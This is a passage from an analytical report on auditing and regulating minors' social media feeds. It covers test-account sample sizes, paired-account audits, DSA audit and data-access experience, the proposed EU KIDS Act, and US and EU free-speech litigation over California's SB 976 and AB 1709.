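where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to those two standards. A difference as large as the one Amnesty recorded on TikTok, from 17% to 44%, would take only about 42 videos in each group.

This formula assumes that the videos are independent, but videos in one person's feed are not. An account that has just received a dieting video is more likely to receive another one next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of videos each account records and ρ is the correlation between videos in the same account. With 200 videos per account and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 10.95. The regulator then needs about 11,550 videos from each group, which requires 58 accounts per group.

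| Videos per account | Correlation within an account | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 73 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 54 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 16 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 216 |

Recording five times as many videos per account reduces the number of accounts needed by only four, so a regulator with limited time should open more accounts and watch each for less time. Regulators most fear a feed that sends some children into a long run of sad videos and spares others. Such a feed has a high correlation within accounts, so it takes the most accounts to measure, as the last row shows.

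Reviewers' mistakes in classifying videos further raise the number of accounts needed. If reviewers miss one harmful video in ten and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones, they will record shares of about 7.4% and 10% instead of 5% and 8%. Because this gap is smaller, the regulator needs 100 accounts per group instead of 58. If she repeats the test every month for a year, she has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm on a platform that has done nothing wrong. She should therefore decide beforehand how many tests she will run and set a stricter standard for each.

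The arithmetic does not show whether the accounts resemble real children. If the accounts skip everything except sad videos, a large sample gives a precise estimate for a kind of viewer who may be rare.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Regulating Algorithmic Filtering on Social Media* (2021), Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah turn this kind of comparison into a general auditing method. A regulator first writes the rule as a statement about two users: if they differ only in a certain respect, their feeds should not differ by more than a set amount. The auditor then gives the system both users as inputs, collects the two feeds and runs a statistical test on the difference, without needing to see the code. Cen and Shah measure the difference by how far the feeds could lead people to different beliefs or decisions. They also find conditions under which the platform loses little by complying,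 especially when it has varied content to choose from.

The method is almost perfectly suited to checking a rule about which data a feed may use. To test compliance with California's SB 976, an investigator could open 120 accounts for 15-year-olds whose parents have not consented, use 60 to watch football and 60 to watch sad videos, and compare what the two groups are shown next. She would also need a second football group, because two accounts with identical histories never receive exactly the same feed. If the feeds of the football and sad-video groups differ no more than those of the two football groups, the viewing histories probably had little or no effect.

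It can also test part of Article 10 of the proposed EU KIDS Act. Testers choose guitar lessons as a topic on every account, then watch each football video to the end on half the accounts and skip them all on the other half. The proposal requires implicit signals to be off by default, so with that setting both halves should keep getting similar feeds. If football fills the feeds of the accounts where it was watched, the company is using what those accounts watched.

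A company could pass this test and still maximise viewing time, for instance if it ranked the guitar lessons by how long adults watch them. Paired accounts show which facts about a user affect her feed, but not what the company is trying to achieve by using those facts.

Cen and Shah's test would work better if the auditor could send two invented users directly to the ranking system. She could then be sure that the same version of the software chose from the same posts for both users on the same day, which she can't be when testing with two phones in an office. Direct access requires the company's cooperation or a legal order.

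### Data from real users

Volunteers can supply records of how real people use a feed, which test accounts lack. Some install a browser extension, as Mozilla's YouTube volunteers did. Others use their right under EU data protection law to request a copy of their data from the platform, then pass it to researchers.

Volunteers are seldom typical users, and studies of minors usually also need a parent's consent. Teenagers who hide their viewing from their parents are unlikely to take part, though they may be most at risk. Browser extensions also don't record what happens in phone apps, where teenagers do most of their scrolling.

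A more basic limitation of donated data is that it doesn't separate the effect of a feed's objective from the user's own choices. If a boy's history is full of fight videos, the feed may have promoted them or he may have sought them out, and researchers can tell which only if something about his feed changed at random. Donations are most useful alongside test accounts, because they show which viewing patterns are common enough for those accounts to imitate.

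### What DSA auditors have examined

*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes an enormous remit for the yearly audits under Article 37 of the DSA. The audits cover obligations from Article 10 to Article 48, so auditors have to divide their attention between recommender systems and other subjects, such as complaint forms and advertising archives.

Solarova and colleagues studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the companies published in late 2024. They looked at how auditors checked compliance with the rules on recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. Auditors used very different methods to check the same rule, and the methods lacked technical depth where machine learning was involved.

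Part of the explanation is the standard the auditors followed, ISAE 3000, which borrows its techniques from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation or repeat procedures themselves. These techniques work for a ledger because a control that works one day will probably work the next, but a feed may change overnight when the company retrains it. The EU's audit rules do not solve this problem, since they require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but set no threshold for any of these.

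Checking documents can also leave an auditor relying on the platform's own account of its system. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who confirmed only that TikTok explains its recommendations would not have discovered that these explanations were false. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and observe what the system does.

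Even with better methods, these auditors could hardly have failed a company for designing its feed to maximise engagement, because the DSA does not prohibit that objective as such.

The second round of audits, for 2024 and 2025, covered 23 platforms and search engines, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) of the accounting firm KPMG. Not every company published on time. The shopping platform Temu and the pornographic site XNXX, which the Commission had added to its list in 2024, had published no audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026).

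### What researchers have obtained

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data. Since 2023, they have been able to ask the largest platforms for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12). According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need to study serious risks in the EU. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, and a regulator must first vet the researchers. The portal for those applications opened in October 2025.

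The public route has disappointed many who tried it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which platforms delayed or refused requests. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), each company has set its own procedure, and some reject projects by interpreting the law's purpose narrowly. The data they provide often differs from what ordinary users see, partly because the DSA does not define "publicly accessible". The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers. Even complete public data would be of limited use here, since a list of posts does not show which ones a platform recommended to a 14-year-old.

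The other route could in principle give access to the predictions, the shortlists and the test results. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team of two computer scientists and a lawyer was among the first to try it. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how, on the day the portal opened, they applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted public posts as well as internal moderation guidelines and records of content that users had reported.

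The team applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment was only an opinion. The Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. On 19 February 2026 it rejected the application on five of seven points. It found that the team had not justified its choice of data and dates well enough or proved that it could keep the data secure. It also found that the team had not proved its members were eligible researchers. They work full-time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

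Goanta and Iamnitchi acknowledge their own mistakes and do not accuse anyone of bad faith. They conclude that applying for data is a legal procedure and that a university needs to involve its lawyers and security staff from the start. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a related problem at less wealthy institutions, where researchers often need data to win a grant but need a grant to get through the application for data.

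Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for platform data by 20 May 2026, but none had obtained access, Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. A Commission official told her that the process was improving as guidance developed. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help move the first requests forward, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

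Outsiders also may not know what data to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission does not require these to be exhaustive. Researchers may request data that a catalogue omits, but they must guess that it exists and describe it precisely enough to show that they need it. A standard list of data would greatly help researchers study what a feed optimises for. It could consist of the shortlist, the predictions, the final scores and the software version for a random sample of minors' sessions, with names removed.

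### Compliance plans under the EU KIDS Act

The proposed EU KIDS Act would make companies produce evidence before anyone accuses them of a breach. According to Rijo, the largest platforms would have to file an audited compliance plan within 30 days, showing how their services meet the duties on safe design. LaCasse reports that the Commission could also order corrections based on an independent auditor's report on a new product or service. The Commission would have to finish investigating a suspected breach within 90 days, whereas it took almost two years to reach even a preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design.

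A company cannot run a long experiment in 30 days, so its first plan will describe how it designed the feed and give whatever results it already has. An auditor could check that description within a week or two by running the 116 accounts in the earlier example and comparing it with the videos they received. Each account would take 100 minutes to record 200 half-minute videos.

The plans would be much more useful if the law specified their contents. It might require a company to name the measure it uses to decide which ranking changes to launch, list the signals it uses for minors at every stage, and attach its log of tests. Otherwise each new auditor may have to work out for itself what to check, as each firm did in the DSA's first round of audits.

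The 90-day limit would spare children years of waiting, but a company could use up most of that time by answering slowly. If the Commission needed a three-month experiment to prove its case, it would have to start the experiment on the first day.

### Holdout experiments on a regulator's order

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants the Commission to issue technical guidance on long holdout experiments, together with surveys of minors' experiences, so that platforms measure risks consistently. The DSA does not expressly let the Commission order a company to run such an experiment, but a company could offer a binding commitment to run one.

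A simple order could require the company to keep a small random share of its teenage users on the January version of the ranking until December, update everyone's safety filters, and survey both groups. If the teenagers on the current version watch 10% more but rate their feeds no better, the year's changes have in effect optimised the feed for viewing time. The comparison would measure the combined effect of every model, weight and launch decision, including those the regulator didn't know about. If the standard deviation of viewing time among teenagers is about equal to its mean, 1,570 teenagers in each group would be enough to detect a 10% difference. Detecting a change in their mental health would take many more.

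The experiment would still miss some effects. Teenagers in the two groups are friends with one another, so a dance that the new ranking made popular will also reach those on the old one, and the measured difference will be too small. A comparison with January also doesn't measure harm that the feed was already doing then, so the regulator needs a third group with a plainer feed.

### Ways to pass a test without changing the feed

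In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A platform could similarly recognise test accounts and show them a different feed. Such accounts are easy to spot if they are new, have no friends and swipe at regular intervals from an office address. Ordinary software against fake accounts may also change what they see, even if the platform does not intend to cheat. Investigators can use older accounts on real phones and compare the results with data donated by users. A large difference would be a reason to inspect the platform's servers.

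A company could also move the optimisation to a part of the system that the rule or the test does not cover. Suppose the law forbids it to rank three videos, A, B and C, by how likely a girl is to finish them, so it ranks them by how likely she is to call them worth her time. But the software that first shortlists two videos picks the ones she is most likely to finish, A and B. The final ranking correctly puts B above A, but she never sees C, which she would have valued far more than A. An auditor who examined only the final formula would find no weight on finishing.

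A company can also get around rules on its feed by using a separate model to learn which notification, sent at what time, is most likely to bring a minor back to the feed. Rules and audits therefore need to cover every system that determines what minors see and when, whatever the company calls it.

### Trade secrets and too few inspectors

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. When X released its weights, marketing sites immediately turned them into advice on getting more attention, which spammers can read too. Rivals could also copy a formula that took years of experiments to find. Neither concern justifies hiding the formula from a regulator or a vetted researcher bound to secrecy, and a company can publish its launch measure and experimental results without revealing the weights.

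The shortage of people is harder to solve. The example with 58 accounts per group produces 23,200 half-minute videos. If two reviewers watch each video, they will spend about 387 hours in total, or almost ten weeks of full-time work for one person, to answer one question about one platform in one language. Software can sort most of the videos, but someone has to check that it sorts them correctly.

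Ireland does an unusual share of the work because most of the largest platforms have their EU base there. Mondaq explains that the Irish regulator has to judge whether each research proposal concerns a serious risk, then monitor the researchers after granting access, which it can withdraw. The KIDS Act would give existing authorities more work. Galissaire notes that they would supervise games platforms and app stores as well as social media, while data protection authorities would keep their own role. The largest platforms would pay a fee towards the cost of supervision, which would help with salaries, but engineers who understand ranking systems are scarce and the platforms pay them better.

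### Which rules can be checked today

| What the rule limits | What outsiders can check now | What requires the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as watch history | Whether changing a history changes the feed | Whether the company keeps or uses data in ways too slight to notice |
| Objective | Which signals affect the feed | Which measure decides what the company launches |
| Ability to change the user | Almost nothing | The reward, the horizon and how the company chose between models |
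| Presentation, such as autoplay | Nearly all of it, on an ordinary phone | How many minors stop at a break |
| Outcome | Which content an account receives | Whether the feed harmed anyone's health |

Rules on presentation are the easiest to enforce, followed closely by rules on data. Enforcing a rule on outcomes means checking both what a feed shows and how it affects users. An investigator with enough accounts can establish that a feed repeats sad videos, but showing that it makes teenagers ill requires an experiment on real teenagers.

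Outsiders cannot verify whether a company is obeying a ban on maximising engagement, but a regulator with the DSA's powers could find out from the company's test results. Test accounts would not reveal whether a company is following limits on training software for long-run reward, though an inspector could find the discount factor in the training code in an afternoon. The inspector would also have to review launch decisions, because the way a company chooses between models can favour long-run reward again.

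## Free-speech objections in the courts

In the United States, courts can strike down even a precise, easily checked rule on feeds, because the First Amendment forbids the government to restrict speech without a strong enough reason. Platforms argue that choosing and ordering a teenager's videos is speech, much like a newspaper editor's choice of stories. If judges agree, a state has to justify interfering; otherwise, the free-speech objection mostly disappears.

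### How strong the reason must be

How strong a reason a state needs to justify a law restricting speech depends mainly on whether the law is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what people say. A ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, but a ban on using them to criticise the mayor is content-based. Courts distrust content-based laws because governments can use them to silence opponents.

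| What the law restricts | Test | What the state must show | Example from California's SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that expresses nothing | Rational basis | A legitimate aim and a reasonable link to it | Personalised feeds, if the latest ruling stands |
| Speech, whatever its content | Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law not much broader than necessary | Private accounts by default (upheld) |
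| Speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim and the least restrictive means of achieving it | Hidden like counts (blocked) |

The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, because opponents can usually name a less restrictive measure that the state did not try.

### What *Moody* left open

The leading case on feeds is the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). It concerned 2021 Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of views on the platforms, which its politicians accused of silencing conservatives.

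The justices relied on older rulings that a state cannot make a newspaper print a politician's reply or make parade organisers admit a group whose message they reject. In their view, Facebook and YouTube make the same kind of choice when they remove hate speech or rank trustworthy sources higher, even if they allow almost everything else. Texas was therefore unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against the two companies' main feeds. But the justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything else the laws covered.

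In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply gives users whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what counts as hateful.

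SB 976 raises the question this footnote left open, because it limits how companies use a minor's behaviour but lets them remove or demote whatever they disapprove of.

### The Ninth Circuit on SB 976

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged SB 976 in 2024. A district judge blocked its limits on notifications and its requirement that companies publish how many minors use their services, and California did not appeal. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on most of what remained in dispute. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion.

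The court blocked the rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Under that rule, a platform could show a minor a post but not how many people had liked it. The rule was content-based because whether a platform broke the law depended on what information it showed. The court thought California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families about them.

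The court upheld the default that makes minors' accounts private. Because the default applies to posts on any subject, it needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The judges accepted as logical, without requiring an experiment, that teenagers would spend less time on an app if they could not seek approval from a worldwide audience. This matters for the other design rules because the evidence about teenagers would often be too weak to meet a stricter standard of proof.

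The court thought it too early to rule on age checks, because the state had not yet written the regulations. It also rejected the complaint that "addictive feed" is too vague. Nelson wrote that a law that simply prohibited "addictive" algorithms might be vague, but SB 976 defines the term by the data a feed uses. Borderline cases do not make a law vague as long as its criteria are clear. AB 1709, California's stricter law for under-16s, is more open to this objection because it uses the phrase "psychologically exploitative features". A prosecutor would have a weaker case relying on that phrase than on the features the law lists.

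The judges did not decide whether personalised feeds are speech. They thought some probably are and others are not, depending on how far an algorithm carries out human editorial directions. A court would have to examine each company's algorithm, so NetChoice could not settle the question on its members' behalf. It had more than a hundred members but had described in detail only how YouTube, Facebook and Instagram worked. The platforms therefore had to sue individually.

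NetChoice had also asked the court to strike down the feed rules for everyone, which requires showing that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its lawful ones. The court wondered whether SB 976 reached ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com, and NetChoice had not explained how such sites recommend content. If a law covered 1,000 sites and violated the rights of five, this kind of challenge would probably fail, even if teenagers spent nearly all their time on those five. The test gives legislators an unfortunate reason to write broad definitions, since a broad law is harder to challenge as a whole.

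### The suits by Google, Meta and TikTok

The three companies filed separate suits against SB 976's feed rules on 13 November 2025. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila denied all three companies' motions to suspend the rules while the cases continue (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). News reports in November about TikTok's defeat refer to this ruling.

Each company told the court what its feed is meant to express. TikTok said its feed conveys that the videos are consistent with its values and that the user will find them informative or entertaining. Judge Davila replied that the companies do not decide what is interesting, but instruct software to find whatever will keep a particular user engaged. He wrote that when YouTube shows someone a series of cat videos, the reason is not that its executives think cats are good. He called the result a mirror of users' own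 perceived interests.

Here he drew on EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which argues that these systems evaluate users instead of messages. He was also not persuaded by the point that human engineers design the systems and choose to maximise engagement, because he thought human involvement cannot turn something that expresses nothing into speech.

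The companies argued that personalisation and content moderation are too intertwined to separate. Davila looked at how each feed works and disagreed. Moderation mostly happens first, when the company removes posts that break its written rules, and SB 976 does not regulate that step. Personalisation happens afterwards, when the feed ranks the remaining posts.

Later in August he also refused to suspend the rules during the appeals, because the companies had not shown that complying would do them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies asked the Ninth Circuit for the same relief in September, MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports. In an October filing quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), California replied that personalised feeds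 are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". TikTok's appeal was still pending on 6 November, Rijo reported.

| Case | Law | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice v. Bonta | SB 976 | Ninth Circuit blocked hidden like counts in September 2025 and left the feed rules in force |
| Separate suits by Google, Meta and TikTok | SB 976 | Judge refused to suspend the feed rules in August 2026; appeals pending in November |
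| Separate suits by Google, Meta and TikTok | AB 1709 | Filed in early November 2026 and pending in the middle of the month |

Even a victory for California on appeal may not be final. Davila ruled only on whether the companies were likely to succeed, and noted that further evidence could show that the rules are unconstitutional.

### Does a behavioural feed express anything?

The ruling is most persuasive on self-harm. All three companies have written rules against hosting videos that encourage it, but their ranking software may promote such a video to a girl who lingers on similar ones. It is hard to call that recommendation the company's message when its own rules prohibit the video.

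The ruling is weaker where it requires what the judge calls a "moral valence". Clay Calvert objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026) that a decision about what will interest people should not get less protection than a decision about what is bad for them. He has a point, since a critic who recommends a comedy because it is funny is speaking without making a moral judgement. The US Supreme Court has also held that a compilation does not need a clear, narrow message to be protected. Similarly, Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises a distinction that protects a company when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one.

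Comparing a feed to a mirror is inaccurate, because X's ranked feed changed some adults' political views in an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. But this effect doesn't prove that the feed's ranking is speech, since a casino's lighting can keep people gambling without expressing anything.

Another difficulty is that few real feeds respond only to users' behaviour. Platforms also demote some posts they dislike, and in *Moody* the justices counted ordering posts by a platform's standards as an expressive choice. Calvert concludes that feeds blend value judgements with predictions of what users want, so courts cannot treat them as one or the other. California can answer this better by focusing on what its law takes away than by asking whether a whole feed is speech. In the three-video example, the company may still demote video A because it considers the video harmful, but it may not use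 the teenager's own history to predict that she will finish it.

The company therefore can no longer tell her, in effect, "you will like this". A bookseller who says this to a customer is plainly engaging in speech. Ranking software makes the same suggestion to millions of people about videos that perhaps nobody at the company has watched. The comparison is weak if the software ranks videos by watch time alone, because it does not need to assess what they contain. It becomes stronger if the company uses a model that assesses whether a video is accurate, original or well made. Companies may therefore have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to build more such judgements into their feeds.

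### Minors' right to receive speech

The companies' second argument does not depend on whether a feed is their own speech. The videos are somebody's speech, and the First Amendment protects people who want to receive it, including minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. EFF makes this argument on teenagers' behalf in the SB 976 case, as *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) explains.

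Davila answered that SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms, so minors can still search for what they want. In that respect it differs from the ban on violent games, which barred shops from selling the games to children at all. But search is a limited substitute for recommendations on a site like YouTube, which hosts about 20 billion videos. If a state let a public library keep all its books but forbade librarians to suggest any to children based on what they had read, most people would think it had restricted the children's access somewhat.

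A court could accept that SB 976 restricts access and still uphold it. The restriction covers videos on every subject, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. The state would rely on its interest in children's health, on parents' power to consent, and on minors' continued ability to search for videos and follow accounts. The companies would reply that there is little evidence that ranking, as opposed to social media in general, causes harm. They would be right, but the Ninth Circuit accepted a logical link when it upheld the private-account requirement.

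### AB 1709 and the gentler alternatives

In early November 2026 the same companies sued to block AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s even if their parents approve. Lecher (2026) reports in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* that the ban takes effect in January. EPIC, the privacy group whose brief influenced the August ruling, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the new suits mostly repeat arguments the court has already rejected.

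If a personalised feed is not speech, whether parents can allow it makes no difference under the First Amendment. But if the Ninth Circuit decides that feeds are speech, or that minors have a right to receive them, AB 1709 will be much harder to defend than SB 976, because SB 976 lets a family that disagrees with the state opt out, while AB 1709 overrides both the child and the parents.

In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, Calvert (2026) calls AB 1709 "deeply flawed on many levels" and wants the federal courts to block it. His main complaint about SB 976 was that minors may want lawful videos like those they have already watched, while California claims to know better. This complaint is stronger against AB 1709, which gives parents no say either. It is less convincing about what teenagers want, since they may regret some of what they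 watch.

In *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*, Rijo (2026) reports that Meta presents its own two-hour limit for teenagers as a better alternative to California's law. Under strict scrutiny, a court could strike down the law if such an alternative protected children about as well. California can reply that companies' own tools, such as TikTok's 60-minute prompt, have a poor record. Meta's new limit is stronger than that prompt because teenagers cannot lift it themselves. But it does not change what they see during the two hours, so it addresses the state's concern about excessive use better than its concern about feeds full of sad videos.

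The ban on autoplay is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than the ban on feeds, because it applies to every video regardless of subject and a teenager can still tap to play the next one. If the two bans can work separately, a court could strike down the feed ban and leave the autoplay ban in force. The Ninth Circuit took this approach with SB 976 when it removed only the like-count rule.

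### Prescribing a better objective

A law that required platforms to optimise for "quality" would be harder to defend in the United States than SB 976's limit on data. If the state defined quality, it would be deciding which videos deserve promotion, and in *Moody* the justices ruled out changing the mix of speech to suit a government's preferences. Leaving the definition to each company would avoid imposing the state's taste but would still compel the company to make editorial judgements. Those judgements would make a feed that a court now regards as merely reflecting users' behaviour more expressive, and so more likely to be protected against the law.

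A duty to optimise for wellbeing would be somewhat easier to defend if it concerned health outcomes, such as sleep or depression, because the state's aim would be unrelated to suppressing ideas, unlike Texas's aim in *Moody*. The justices accepted in that case that many possible aims in regulating social media could meet that condition, and remarked that nobody had worried about how newspaper opinion pages affected adolescents' mental health. But a company might be able to improve these outcomes only by showing fewer videos about sadness or body image. If a regulator told it which subjects to reduce, the law would start to look content-based.

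Giving primary weight to users' stated preferences, as the proposed EU KIDS Act would require, is probably the easiest kind of prescribed objective to defend. The user decides what she wants more of, so the state favours no subject or view. Under the reasoning of the August ruling, a feed based on her survey answers may be no more expressive than one based on her viewing. YouTube told the court that it already optimises for long-term user satisfaction, and the judge did not consider its feed more expressive for that reason. A simple ban on maximising minors' watch time would be even easier to defend, since the company could choose any other goal.

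Limits on data carry a separate legal risk because of *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs to them. The platforms argue that SB 976 similarly stops them from using information to tailor what they say. Davila distinguished the cases, reasoning that the drug companies already had a message and the data only made it more effective. That distinction holds only if the feed has no message, so an appeals court that found one would have to take *Sorrell* much more seriously.

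### Section 230 and *Anderson v. TikTok*

The platforms also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state laws. The complaints against AB 1709 cite both Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

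*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) shows why the two arguments can conflict. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after attempting a dangerous stunt called the "blackout challenge". Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok had recommended a video of it on Nylah's For You feed. A district court dismissed the suit under Section 230, but in August 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived much of it. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's selection of other people's posts is its own expression, its recommendations are its own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for the speech of others. They added that TikTok's feed fell outside the exception for purely behavioural feeds because it allegedly drew on Nylah's age and other personal characteristics as well as her activity.

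A platform that persuades a court to treat its feed as speech may therefore find it harder to avoid liability for what the feed recommends. Companies reply that they can claim both protections, because publishers select other people's work and Congress chose to shield online publishers from liability for that work. The Fourth Circuit came close to this view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), when it held that Section 230 barred a suit over Facebook's recommendation of racist material. The appeals courts disagree, and *Anderson* does not bind the judges in California.

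*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, discusses this trade-off and notes that the August ruling on SB 976 calls it into question. A platform might lose both protections if courts treat ranking as neither its own speech nor simply the publication of other people's speech.

| How a court regards a recommendation | First Amendment challenge to a feed law | Section 230 defence in a damages suit |
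|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | Stronger | Weaker, on the reasoning in *Anderson* |
| Other people's speech, which the platform passes on | Weaker for the platform, though users may still object | Stronger |
| Product design that expresses nothing | Weaker | Weaker |

The last row is the most useful one for states and families, but the August ruling only partly fits it. Davila accepted California's description of the feeds as "dumb pipes" that emit what they are fed. A platform facing a lawsuit could quote that phrase to argue that it merely passed on someone else's video. Lawyers for injured children would have to reply that the company designed the feed to deliver more of whatever kept a child watching.

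Even where Section 230 applies, a company may have to go to trial. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in the social media addiction litigation, holding at that stage that the law can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). The states' case against Meta went to trial that week.

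### Proportionality in Europe

European judges would ask different questions about a rule such as Article 10 of the EU KIDS Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and information in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Article 24 gives children the right to the protection and care they need and the right to express their views, and it requires public authorities to make children's best interests a primary consideration. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also gives them a right to seek and receive information, so children's rights support arguments both for and against such a rule.

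A platform would not have to prove that its feed is speech to get a hearing, since a restriction on its feed also limits its business. Judges would then apply a test of proportionality. In the case of Article 10, which would switch off implicit signals for minors by default, they would ask:

1. Does the rule pursue a legitimate aim? Protecting children's health clearly is one.
2. Is it suitable for achieving that aim? The evidence that engagement ranking itself harms minors is indirect, but EU courts usually allow legislators some discretion when the science is uncertain.
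3. Is it necessary, or would a milder measure work as well? A platform could propose an optional feed without profiling. The Commission could reply that few children would find or choose it.
4. Does the benefit justify the burden on everyone's rights? The possibility of switching the signals back on helps the Commission here.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice considered copyright rules that in practice require some platforms to filter uploads. It accepted that the rules restrict freedom of expression but upheld them because the legislation contained safeguards for lawful posts. Restrictions on business freedom are generally easier to justify, since the court gives public authorities wide scope to intervene in the economy.

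The KIDS Act's age limit for accounts would be harder to defend in court than its rules on feeds. A 14-year-old with a plainer feed can still post and look for information, but one whose parents refuse to set up an account can do much less of either. Judges would have to ask whether safer feeds alone could protect her well enough, and the Commission could not easily answer that until someone had tested such feeds on teenagers.
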